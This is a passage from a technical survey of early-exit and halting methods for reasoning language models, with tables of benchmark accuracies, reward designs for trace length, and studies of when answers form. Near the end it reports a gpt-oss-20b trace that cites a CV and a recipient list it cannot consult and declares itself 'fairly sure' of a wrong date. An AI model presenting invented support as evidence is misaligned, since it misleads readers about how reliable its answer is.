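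Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well a perfect rule could do. Their hindsight oracle compares a model's answers under several token caps with the answer key and picks the smallest cap that gives a correct answer. For gpt-oss-20b on maths and science, it scores 89.4%, compared with 82.4% for full reasoning. Some of this advantage is luck, because the oracle needs only one correct answer. If a model guessed at random on two-option questions under each of four caps, the oracle would score 94%. The gap therefore overstates what a real rule could gain, particularly on HaluEval, where every question has two options.

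The table gives average accuracy for two of the models.

| Rule | What it measures | Maths and science, gpt-oss-20b | Maths and science, Qwen3.5-4B | Factuality, gpt-oss-20b | Factuality, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | The answer key | 89.4% | 86.5% | 70.3% | 68.3% |
| Full reasoning | – | 82.4% | 80.2% | 61.1% | 56.9% |
| Direct answer | – | 38.1% | 46.9% | 53.6% | 52.4% |
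| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty statistics | 82.4% | 80.2% | 60.9% | 57.3% |
| PUMA | Repetition, then trial answers | 79.9% | 65.1% | 60.5% | 51.7% |
| DEER | Confidence | 77.3% | 68.6% | 59.4% | 46.5% |
| EntroCut | Entropy | 77.3% | 70.0% | 59.5% | 45.9% |
| Answer Convergence | Agreement | 74.1% | 65.6% | 60.9% | 53.3% |
| Dynasor | Agreement | 70.9% | 51.9% | 61.0% | 51.0% |
| DTSR-1 | The model's own rating of whether it has reasoned enough | 70.4% | 52.9% | 60.0% | 49.0% |
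| Thought Calibration | Internal activations | 66.1% | 30.8% | 60.2% | 49.2% |
| CoDE-Stop | Changes in confidence | 60.1% | 53.2% | 59.3% | 45.5% |
| Terminator | Internal activations | 45.0% | 57.2% | 54.9% | 53.1% |

Statistical Early Exit matches full reasoning on accuracy, but it also uses about as many tokens. To take cost into account, Nguyen and colleagues multiply two fractions. One is the share of the accuracy gap between direct answers and the oracle that a rule closes. The other is the oracle's token count divided by the rule's, up to a maximum of 1. A rule that closes half the gap with twice the oracle's tokens scores 0.25. On maths and science with gpt-oss-20b, DEER scores 0.381 and Statistical Early Exit 0.191. On programming, no rule scored above 0.15 except with Gemma. (Nguyen and colleagues left Dynasor, PUMA and Answer Convergence out of the programming test, because those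 rules would have had to write a complete program at every check.)

Most wrong answers came from rules stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. Terminator, Thought Calibration, Dynasor and CoDE-Stop stopped too early most often. Other errors came from letting the model reason past a correct answer that it never recovered, or from stopping in a trace that kept switching between right and wrong answers. These two situations were less common, but rules often failed when they arose.

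On the factuality tests, stopping early was sometimes worse than not reasoning at all, mostly with the Qwen3.5 models. With both Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, seven of the ten rules scored below direct answers. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, got 52.4% with direct answers and 46.5% with DEER. Only Terminator scored below direct answers with Gemma and R1-Qwen3-8B, and no rule did with gpt-oss-20b. With R1-Qwen3-8B, DEER beat full reasoning by 56.5% to 54.0%. Overconfidence may be part of the cause of the low Qwen3.5 scores, given what DEER's developers found with the earlier Qwen3.

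These rules may work better in other settings. The largest of the five models has about 20 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and stronger models may give more reliable signals. Nguyen and colleagues used most rules with their default settings, so some thresholds may have suited the models poorly. They retrained Terminator and Thought Calibration on maths problems alone, which puts both at a disadvantage on programming and factual questions. However, they measured computation only in generated tokens, which leaves out the time and memory that frequent checks require.

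### What accuracy scores leave out

Waiting longer is also risky, because a model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Nguyen and colleagues took cases where one rule stopped on a correct answer and measured how often the answers from rules that stopped later in the same trace were wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, the later answers were wrong 0.8% of the time on AIME problems and 13.3% of the time on graduate-level science questions. For R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, they were wrong 20.6% of the time. Not all of these errors are evidence that further reasoning did harm, because a model with a constant 80% chance of answering correctly would get 20% of its later answers wrong even if the extra reasoning had no effect.

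In a second test that allows for this, Nguyen and colleagues used the eight answers they had drawn at each random cut to fit the best accuracy curve that never falls. They then simulated how much apparent decline chance alone would produce around that curve. The real declines exceeded the simulated ones by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Additional reasoning therefore does sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but the average effect is small.

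How often a model resumed its reasoning in the answer depended on where the rule had stopped it. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma after about a fifth of the earliest stops and almost none of the late ones. In Qwen3.5-4B, resumed reasoning was common after early stops, then became less common, then increased again towards the end of the trace. This might explain some of Qwen3.5-4B's low factuality scores, because the final answer was limited to 2,048 tokens, and a model that resumed a long line of reasoning could run out of tokens before answering and score zero.

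When a rule stops the model early, the trace may barely support the answer, even if the answer is correct. For four of the rules, Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, rate from 10 to 100 how well the remaining trace supported the answer. On TruthfulQA, gpt-oss-20b's correct answers averaged 88.8 with full traces. The average was 9.8 points lower with DEER, the smallest drop for any rule and model on that test, and 60.1 points lower with Terminator. When support is low, the model may have had the answer from the start, or it may have stopped at a default answer that happened to be right. Either way, the trace gives readers less evidence for checking the answer.

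An automated judge measures this poorly. A judge that looks for a full derivation will tend to give shorter traces lower scores, even if the missing steps were unnecessary. Full traces also got low scores, and in 49% of those cases the main reason the judge gave was that the trace contradicted the final answer. Either these models often give answers that contradict their own reasoning or the judge often misreads it, and the scores alone don't show which.

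## Models trained to decide when to stop

The rules described so far interrupt a model from outside. Developers can also train the model to end its own trace, usually with reinforcement learning. The model answers practice questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns to reason for more or less time depending on how trace length affects its score.

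### What a price per token rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 0.02. If A(t) is the stop-now accuracy after t thousand tokens, stopping there earns on average

A(t) − 0.02t

Another 1,000 tokens are worth generating only if they are expected to raise accuracy by more than two percentage points. Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% if it answers without reasoning, and 75%, 83%, 86% and 87% if it stops after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. The third thousand tokens add three points and the fourth thousand add one, so the best policy is to stop after 3,000 tokens, with 86% accuracy.

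Looking 1,000 tokens ahead is enough here because the gains keep shrinking. But a model counting letters may gain nothing until it finishes the count. If the next 3,000 tokens add nothing and the 1,000 after that add 40 points, the model should continue, because the gain of 0.40 exceeds the token penalty of 0.08. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a separate stopping policy on the general form of this rule, which is to continue only while the expected future improvement exceeds the token penalty.

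A per-token penalty can make giving the default answer the best policy, even though the penalty doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Suppose the familiar answer to a familiar-looking kind of question is right 99% of the time, and 1,000 tokens of checking would catch every exception. Checking would raise accuracy by one percentage point, but the penalty for those tokens would offset a two-point gain. A model that maximises its reward will therefore give the familiar answer at once and get every exception wrong.

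### One price for unequal questions

In the common version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer of length l earns 1 − γl, where γ is the penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. *PACE* (2026) derives from this that if a question needs at least L tokens to solve, solving it earns a positive reward only when γ is below 1/L. With a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, an instant wrong answer scores higher than a correct one on any question that needs more than 50,000 tokens. The limit is lower in practice because guesses are sometimes right. If a guess succeeds 30% of the time, even a certain solution has to take fewer than 35,000 tokens to earn more than guessing does on average. Lowering the penalty keeps hard questions rewarding to solve but does little to shorten the reasoning on easy ones.

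One remedy is to vary the penalty with difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) lets the model attempt each practice question several times and multiplies the penalty on correct answers by the share of attempts that succeeded, raised to a constant power. With a power of 1, a correct answer to a question that the model solves in 2 of 16 attempts gets an eighth of the full penalty. Attempts that hit the length limit without finishing always get the full penalty, so the model can't gain by rambling.

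Once the model is in use, it has no such success rate, so it has to judge from the question and its reasoning so far which training questions this one resembles. A hard question that looks like an easy one tends to get a short trace.

A question's difficulty also doesn't indicate how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a mistake about a drug dose does ten times as much harm as a mistake in a quiz. An extra 1,000 tokens on the dose question are then worth 0.02 points even if they raise accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but a model trained with the same token penalty for every question will stop when the gain falls below 2 percentage points. Adjusting the penalty for difficulty could make this worse, because a dose calculation that the model usually gets right would carry nearly the full penalty.

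### Rewarding the earliest correct exit

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) replaces the per-token penalty with a comparison between answers given at different points in the same reasoning trace. It builds on GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. S-GRPO samples one full trace, cuts it at eight random positions and forces an answer at each. The first correct answer gets a reward of 1, the next correct one 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, while wrong answers get 0. The table shows an invented case with four cuts.

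| Exit | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | Wrong | 0 | −0.35 |
| Second cut | Right | 1 | +0.65 |
| Third cut | Right | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| Fourth cut | Wrong | 0 | −0.35 |
| Full trace | Right | 0.25 | −0.10 |

Training makes the second exit more likely and the full trace slightly less likely, even though the full trace's answer is correct. If only the full trace had been correct, it would have received a reward of 1, regardless of its length, and the others 0. The problem that *PACE* describes therefore does not affect hard questions.

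In the tests, S-GRPO worked better than a length penalty that favoured correct answers of below-average length. On AIME 2024 problems, R1-Distill-14B scored 64.4% both before and after S-GRPO training, but used 40% fewer tokens afterwards. With the length penalty, it scored 55.0%. The penalty didn't always lower accuracy. Averaged over five sets of questions, Qwen3-14B scored 84.4% before training, 84.5% with the penalty and 85.8% with S-GRPO.

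The halving is steep enough to reward stopping too soon. Suppose an early exit is right 65% of the time and the full trace is right 90% of the time, including every time the early exit is right. The early exit earns 0.65 on average. The full trace earns 0.5 in the 65% of cases where the early exit was already right and 1 in another 25%, for an average of 0.575. Stopping early therefore earns more, even though continuing would correct a quarter of all answers.

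### Learning from short traces and from segments

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, shortened traces without penalizing length. Their method, SAGE, keeps several unfinished traces, samples several possible next steps for each, and retains the traces with the highest average log-probability per token. It accepts a trace when the model writes the closing marker. An earlier version of the search worked token by token. With that version, R1-Distill-7B scored 92% on 100 maths problems with 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens from ordinary sampling.

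During training, SAGE produced two of the eight attempts at each question, and ordinary sampling produced the other six. R1-Distill-7B then scored 93.0% on MATH-500 with 2,141 tokens, compared with 92.0% and 3,219 tokens when trained with GRPO alone. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's traces shrank by 45%, but its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models have an implicit ability to stop at the right time, which ordinary sampling hides. But the search also chooses between lines of reasoning, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning steps rather than better timing. A high average probability means that the text is predictable to the model, and a familiar mistake can be predictable too. In training, the reward for correct answers guards against such mistakes, but only on questions with an answer key.

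A single reward for a whole trace carries little information about where the trace should have ended. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore spreads the length penalty over blocks of tokens according to how much each block raises the model's probability of the correct answer. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) divide traces at the points where the model commits to an answer, for instance by writing "the answer is". Their method, DASH, rewards segments that lead to a correct answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one, with a penalty that grows towards the end of the segment. The reward shrinks each time the model merely confirms a correct answer.

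In the invented trace about numbers divisible by 3 or 5, the model gets 26 three times, notices the double count, and then gets 23 three times. If the model had written each answer down, DASH would penalise the recounts that gave 26 again, fully reward the step where it noticed the double count, and give less reward for each later confirmation of 23. A plain length penalty penalises all of these tokens equally.

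Lee and colleagues compared DASH with a bonus for short correct traces. On AIME 2024, the bonus lowered the accuracy of a small Nemotron model from 60.5% to 58.5%, and the model rarely recovered from a wrong intermediate answer. Adding DASH to a variant of GRPO raised accuracy from 62.2% to 65.3%. On AIME 2025, however, it lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%.

### How Settle can entrench an early error

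All these rewards require an answer key. *SETTLE* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) instead taught models when to stop by using their own answers as labels. The method has four steps.

1. The model writes 1,000 traces, 20 for each of 50 maths problems, with a cap of 8,192 tokens.
2. Software picks up to 40 positions in each trace, at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait", and forces a short answer at each position and at the end.
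3. A position gets the label "stop" if its answer and every later one match the answer at the end. Otherwise, it gets "continue".
4. Training makes the closing marker more likely at "stop" positions and less likely at "continue" positions.

The loss is −w log p at a "stop" position and −log(1 − p) at a "continue" position, where p is the probability the model gives the closing marker. A larger weight w trains the model more strongly to stop. Another term keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. When Brown and colleagues removed that term, the model repeated closing markers or gave no final answer, and its accuracy fell to 0.03%.

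Step 3 uses the same definition as Liu and Wang's classifier, but Settle trains the model itself, so no separate classifier has to monitor the trace after training. In one training trace, about a pie chart, the forced answer is 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, changes to 106, and returns to 107 for good after 1,573 tokens. The "stop" labels begin at 1,573 tokens, even though the first 107 was also correct.

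On MATH-500, Settle reduced Qwen3-4B's token use from 4,829 to 2,904, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Both accuracies include forced answers for any traces that reached the 16,384-token cap. Capping the original model at 4,096 tokens gave 87.7% accuracy. Training also made the closing marker's probability more predictive of whether a correct answer would last. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of unfinished traces of equal length that both gave the correct answer at that point, but only one of which kept it at every later check. In about 70% of pairs, Settle's closing probability was higher for the trace that kept its answer, while the original model's was no better than chance.

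The labels can train the model to stop before it corrects a mistake. In the counting example, Settle would correctly label the positions with 26 "continue" and those with 23 "stop". But suppose that in another attempt the model never corrects the double count. Every forced answer is then 26, so Settle labels every position "stop". Training on these labels makes the model more likely to end its trace right after the first count, before a recheck that could expose the mistake.

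Brown and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing their labels with labels based on the correct answers.

| Forced answers from this position on | Positions | Settle's label | Label from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 20,089 | Stop | Stop |
| Some correct, some wrong | 18,264 | Continue | Continue |
| All wrong, and the same | 689 | Stop | Continue |
| All wrong, but changing | 958 | Continue | Continue |

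The 689 positions make up 3.3% of the "stop" labels and come from 58 traces. Brown and colleagues consider stopping there desirable because the rest of the recorded trace used tokens without correcting the answer, but a different continuation from the same point might have corrected it. Also, 45.9% of the training traces reached the 8,192-token cap. Their "final" answer is only the one the model favoured at the cutoff, so a wrong answer that looks settled might have changed later.

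These labels did no visible harm on MATH-500. Models trained on Settle's labels scored 94.7%, and those trained on answer-key labels scored 94.4%. When Brown and colleagues added harder problems to the training set, the two kinds of label disagreed at 1,915 positions instead of 632 (counting only those that fit the training length). Models trained on Settle's labels then scored 94.4%, and those trained on answer-key labels scored 95.0%. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and rests on three training runs for each kind of label. MATH-500 is also poorly suited to detecting entrenched errors, because the original model gets only about one question in twenty wrong.

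On other questions, Settle lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 44.5% on Minerva (272 problems) and raised it from 66.6% to 70.4% on OlympiadBench (674 problems). Neither result shows how much the 689 labels contributed, because Settle can also stop a model on an answer the model would have corrected.

Like a single penalty per token, a single value of the weight w does not suit every set of problems. The value that worked on MATH-500 lowered accuracy on a set of harder problems from 85.6% to 80.5%. A weight a quarter as large kept accuracy at 84.6%, but it saved only 8% of tokens on AMC 2023, another maths competition, compared with about 36% for the original weight.

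### Exit points at the first sign of the final answer

*Terminator* starts its "stop" labels even earlier. To make them, another language model reads each finished trace and finds where the reasoning first arrives at the final answer, right or wrong. Everything after that counts as unnecessary, including any reconsideration. If a model reaches 107, switches to 106 and comes back to 107, the labels begin at the first 107.

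The stopping module is a copy of the model's last layer with a new output attached. At every token, it predicts whether the final answer has already appeared, and the software closes the trace when most of the last ten predictions are positive. The developers train it to detect the model's own final answer because the correct one may never appear in the trace. When the model gets a question wrong, this trains the module to stop as soon as the wrong answer appears. The module also has to predict during a trace which answer will be final, so it may stop at one that the model would have dropped. This could be one reason Terminator so often stopped too early in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

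### An internal direction that controls stopping

Training can also act on the activations that lead a model to stop. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, studied correct traces from R1-Distill-7B. In each trace they found the point after which the model gave the first token of the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9. They averaged the activations after that point, subtracted the average from before it, and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. While the model was generating text, they changed the activations h at one layer to

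h + (α/100) m u

where m is the average size of the activations and α is the strength of the push, in percent.

The push affected how long the model reasoned before stopping. At layer 18 of 28, stronger pushes went with shorter traces (correlation −0.82). At layer 6, a positive push made the model stop almost immediately, and a negative one kept it from finishing. An equally strong push at layer 6 along a different direction, taken from a guessing game, had almost no effect on trace length. This is better evidence of causation than a classifier provides, because a classifier could detect a signal that accompanies stopping without causing it.

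The direction controls whether the model stops, regardless of whether it has reasoned enough to answer. A push of 10% at layer 18 shortened traces by 31% and lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%. Jayabahu and Adeleke therefore used an answer key to decide when the push should apply. They made the model answer at points throughout each training trace, found the earliest correct answer, and trained the first part of the network to produce the pushed activations from that point on.

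This training used only 24 problems and shortened reasoning by about 24% on five other sets of questions, with accuracy within about two points of the original. The same training with the guessing-game direction or a random direction changed trace length on AMC problems by 3% or less. The earliest correct answer can be a lucky guess, so some of the training may have taught the model to stop before its reasoning supported the answer.

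### Halting inside the network

A network can also repeat a computation internally before it produces anything, and decide for itself how many times. No text records the decision. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced an early version for networks that apply the same layers again and again. After each step n, a halting unit computes

h(n) = σ(W s(n) + b)

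where s(n) is the network's internal state, W and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The network stops at the first step N where h(1) + … + h(N) reaches 0.99. Its output is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps, with h(n) as the weight of each step before the last. The last step gets the remainder R, which brings the weights to 1.

If the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three steps and weights their answers by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The first step's answer counts for more than the last one's, so early, tentative answers can directly affect the output, though Graves expected training to concentrate the weight on a single step.

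Training minimises the prediction error plus τ(N + R), where τ sets how heavily computation is penalised. Graves tested this on a task in which the network had to tell whether a list of up to 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Without extra steps, the network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive steps and τ at 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. The results depended heavily on τ, which Graves had to choose by hand. Graves also set b to 1 at the start of training to prevent very long computations, so the untrained network already tended to halt early.

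Penalizing the expected number of steps instead led networks to give the first step nearly all the halting probability, keep computing, and make their later outputs large enough to dominate the average. Anyone reading only the halting probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the answer came from the first step.

*PonderNet* (2021) made halting a matter of chance. If λ(n) is the probability of halting at step n after getting that far, the overall probability of halting there is

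p(n) = λ(n) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(n − 1))

and the training loss is

L = Σ p(n) × error(n) + β KL(p ‖ geometric)

The first term is the average error over all the steps at which the network might stop. The second, with weight β, penalises the network when its distribution of stopping steps departs from a geometric distribution whose average the designer chooses. If that average is five steps, training favours a very different stopping pattern only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

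That term should also keep the network trying different numbers of steps, but it may not be enough. In the binary-addition experiments of *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), networks trained to halt in the PonderNet style often stopped after nearly the same number of steps every time, so the learned rule in effect became a fixed cap.

Language models now use the same idea. Ouro, a family of models from 2025, passes each token through the same stack of layers several times. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), Ouro can stop at the first pass where the cumulative exit probability reaches a set threshold. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) reports that the final stage of training adjusts only the part that decides when to exit, based on how much one more pass would help. This is the rule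 from the start of this section applied only one pass ahead, so it could miss a gain that takes two passes to appear.

*CosmicFish-HRM* (Lakkapragada, 2026) combines learned halting with a bias set by hand. This very small language model (83 million parameters) can take up to 16 internal steps. After each step, it computes scores for halting and continuing, and it halts if the halting score is higher. Training adds a penalty of 0.01 per step. At inference, the software adds 0.35 to the halting score, so the model stops even when the score for continuing is up to 0.35 higher. The bias leaves the model fewer steps to revise an early answer, though it doesn't directly favour any particular answer.

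Lakkapragada reports that harder prompts get more steps, with an average of 2.8 for completing "The capital of France is" and 8.4 for a word problem about a bat and a ball. But a version of the model trained to follow instructions used an average of 15 steps per token to reply to "Hello", and 10.5 to answer that 5 + 5 = 25.

The reported spread also suggests that the halting is cruder than these averages imply. Across the benchmarks, the model took 2.7 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 5.95. For a quantity between 0 and 16 with that average, the largest possible standard deviation is 5.98, which occurs only when every value is either 0 or 16. The model must therefore have stopped almost immediately on most inputs and run to the limit on about one in six. An average of eight steps could mean that half the tokens ran for the maximum number of steps and the rest for almost none.

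## How early the answer forms and how often reasoning overturns it

If a model keeps its direct answer throughout the trace, a stopping rule can cut the trace anywhere without affecting accuracy. Researchers have measured how often this happens and found very different results.

### Traces in which the answer never changes

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of the reasoning trace. This gives a trajectory of answers A(0), A(1), …, A(n), from the direct answer A(0) to the final answer A(n). The four tasks were answering multiple-choice questions with four options, solving maths problems with a short numeric answer, writing a query for a search tool, and picking one tool from a list. They counted two search queries as the same answer if their vector representations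 were similar enough.

Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The share of traces with no change varied greatly by task.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, ignoring brief flips | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 56.1% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 74.7% |
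| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 9.9% |

The 32% figure therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Excluding the tool-choice task, where the model almost never changed its answer, the answer changed in 43% of traces, or 51% counting brief flips. The 760-token figure is close to the unweighted average of the four tasks' figures, and the tool-choice figure seems to come from only the dozen or so traces in 1,000 where the answer changed.

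The numeric result is the least favourable to the claim that models decide early. Removing nearly all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 60 percentage points on numeric problems, compared with 15 on multiple choice.

### Filtering out brief flips

Many changes don't last. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's answer changed 3.6 times per trace on average, often leaving an option for a sentence or two and then returning to it. Datta and colleagues filter out these flips with a rule they call hold-for-k. A new answer counts only once the model has given it after k sentences in a row, and until then the previous answer stands. Take k = 3 and this trajectory:

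C C C B C C C D D D D

The raw sequence has three changes. Smoothing removes B and records the switch to D at the third D, leaving one change. On the multiple-choice questions, smoothing reduced the average number of changes from 3.6 to 0.6.

The rule can also hide real changes. If the model switches to D in its last two sentences, the smoothed trajectory stays at C to the end, even though the final answer is D. This matters most for short traces. For gpt-oss-20b's search queries, smoothing raised the share of traces with no change from 74.7% to 97.3%, and the traces that did change were only about 200 tokens long. Some of the changes it removed may have been late decisions.

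### Answers that arrive step by step

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that answers almost never formed early. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B, an older model that writes short worked solutions, solve 200 school-level maths word problems from GSM8K, and stopped it after each step to ask for the answer.

| Model | No steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
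| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 49% |

Garcia divides accuracy after the first step by accuracy at the end, which gives 3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger one. These ratios rest on about four correct early answers per model. The larger model also did worse than the smaller one with its full solution, which is odd, so the scoring may have missed some correct answers, including early ones. But a second test gave a similar result. When Garcia gave the smaller model increasingly long pieces of a known correct solution, its accuracy rose from 5% after one step to 53% after three and 99% at the end.

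### Why the two results differ

Garcia counted only correct answers, while Datta and colleagues counted any answer that stayed the same, right or wrong. The difference is large on hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Datta and colleagues report 5.2% accuracy, yet the answer never changed in 39.2% of traces. Even if all the correct answers came from those traces, the answer was wrong from start to finish in at least 34% of all traces.

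Answer format also affects how often the first answer matches the final one. A random first guess among four options matches a quarter of the time, but a random guess at a free number almost never does. Datta and colleagues used only numeric questions whose answer fits in one token. Qwen's models write numbers one digit at a time, so their answers should range from 0 to 9, which makes them much easier to guess by luck than Garcia's. A gpt-oss token can hold up to three digits, which may partly explain why gpt-oss-20b kept its first numeric answer less often.

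The two papers also measured different points in the reasoning. An answer can be missing after the first step and still settle long before the end. Garcia's models wrote a few steps and stopped when they had a result, whereas Qwen3-4B's traces averaged about 2,000 tokens on numeric problems, which leaves a lot of room for checking. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model could give the correct answer at a given point from whether that answer stays correct at every later check.

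*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point where a model settles on an answer. It defined the commitment boundary as the sentence i with the largest rise in confidence, p(i) − p(i − 1), where p(i) is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so confidence mostly rose in one jump rather than gradually. Gemma 4 26B often settled after 13% to 23% of its tokens, much earlier than gpt-oss-20b, which often settled after 43% to 68%. The study left out every question that the model answered correctly without reasoning, so these figures describe traces in which the reasoning contributed to the answer.

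How early the answer forms also depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy recall questions, the classifiers could identify the answer long before another model reading the trace could. On hard, multi-step science questions, the answer developed during the reasoning.

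Forced answers can be misleading because a model may just repeat the last answer in the text. Garcia gave models solutions with correct steps but a wrong number in the final line. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong number on all 200 questions, Qwen3-8B on 73% and Qwen3-14B on 48%, but Qwen 2.5-32B on only 1%. In another version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated a wrong number 59% of the time when the number came last but only 2% of the time when it came before the question. So if a trace contains "maybe it's B", an answer forced at that point may be B even if the model hasn't decided. Such copying could cause some of the brief flips, and some of the sudden jumps in confidence could mark the sentence where the model first writes down its result.

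The same problem affects a test that Scalena and colleagues ran on gpt-oss-20b. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the commitment boundary and ended the trace there, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and kept the whole trace, it stayed the same in 95%. The later text evidently matters less, but in the second case the model could also still read the unaltered text before the boundary, which probably contained the answer.

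### Wrong first answers that survive reasoning

A stopping rule does the most damage when it cuts off reasoning that would have corrected a wrong first answer. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two Qwen models for a direct answer and then had them solve the same question with full reasoning. The table shows the share of wrong direct answers that the models repeated after full reasoning.

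| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 26.2% | 32.4% |
| DetectBench (hidden clues in a text) | 35.5% | 34.9% |
| MuSR (puzzles told as stories) | 61.9% | 58.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B got 100 of the 350 questions wrong after reasoning, and 48 of those wrong answers matched its direct answer. On MuSR, 52 of 80 wrong answers did. Many errors that look like the result of a rule stopping the model too soon would therefore have been the same if the model had finished reasoning.

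These figures don't show that the first answer influenced the reasoning. A hard question can mislead independent solvers in the same way, and Shen and Yao don't report how often an independent solver makes the same mistakes. Suppose a set of three-option questions has a tempting wrong option, and any solver picks it 70% of the time, the correct option 20% and the third option 10%. If one solver gets a question wrong, a second solver who knows nothing about the first will give the same wrong answer 62.5% of the time, which is as high as the highest figure in the table. A fair test would compare the model's repeated errors with those of a different model of similar accuracy on the same questions.

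Even with that comparison, researchers would have to measure the share of repeated errors at several trace lengths, not just after full reasoning, to tell a starting-point bias from a drift bias. As traces get longer, the share should fall if the bias comes from the starting point and level off or rise if it comes from drift.

### Why more computation by one model can repeat its error

Shen and Yao argue that repeated computation by one model is not independent evidence. Their formal argument concerns voting, where a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer wins. Let p be the probability that a single answer is correct, and κ the share of wrong answers that agree on the most popular wrong one. They define the truth margin as

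Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

which is the expected vote share of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. Suppose p is 0.4. If only 30% of the wrong answers agree, the margin is 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22, and a large vote will almost always be right. If 90% of them agree, the margin is 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14. A single answer is then right 40% of the time, but a vote among 101 answers is right only about 7% of the time.

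This is another form of drift bias, with each vote as a piece of evidence. The votes are independent in the calculation, but they all come from a model with the same bias, and drawing more of them doesn't change p or κ.

Mistakes seem to recur within one model. Scalena and colleagues compared the temporary answers that gpt-oss-20b held with confidence in separate traces of the same maths problem. The median overlap was 0.71, as if two traces made seven different guesses between them and shared five. Shen and Yao had models answer each question 20 times and found that, when the vote was wrong, the wrong answers clustered on one option more than chance would predict. This is partly because they looked at questions where the vote was wrong, and a wrong answer can hardly win a vote unless many samples agree on it.

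Shen and Yao also compared two panels of solvers on questions where Qwen3-8B's answer had changed between an intermediate point and the end of its reasoning. One panel was three fresh runs of Qwen3-8B and the other was three different models. None of the solvers saw the earlier answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the mixed panel was right 54.7% of the time and the Qwen panel 24.5%. On MuSR, the gap was only 4.7 points. However, the mixed panel included much larger models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, so it may have done better partly because its members knew more, not just because they made different mistakes.

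Asking the model to choose between its own answers didn't help much either. Qwen3-8B was shown its intermediate and final answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which were unlabelled and in balanced order. It chose the final answer 95.1% of the time. When only the intermediate answer was correct, it chose that answer 6.7% of the time.

### Reasoning that defends a guess

A bias similar to the one in voting can build up inside a single trace. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without access to outside sources. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b writes that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then mentions a CV and a published list of recipients, neither of which it can look up, and ends by describing itself as "fairly sure" of the date, which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues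 call this confirmation bias, the tendency to find or invent support for what one already believes.

They also recorded where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. Their conclusion that wrong answers appear earlier with more reasoning is true only when position is measured as a share of the trace. The high-effort traces were on average more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably came after about three times as many tokens. The high-effort traces also had more text after the guess, and the model repeated the guess more often in that text.

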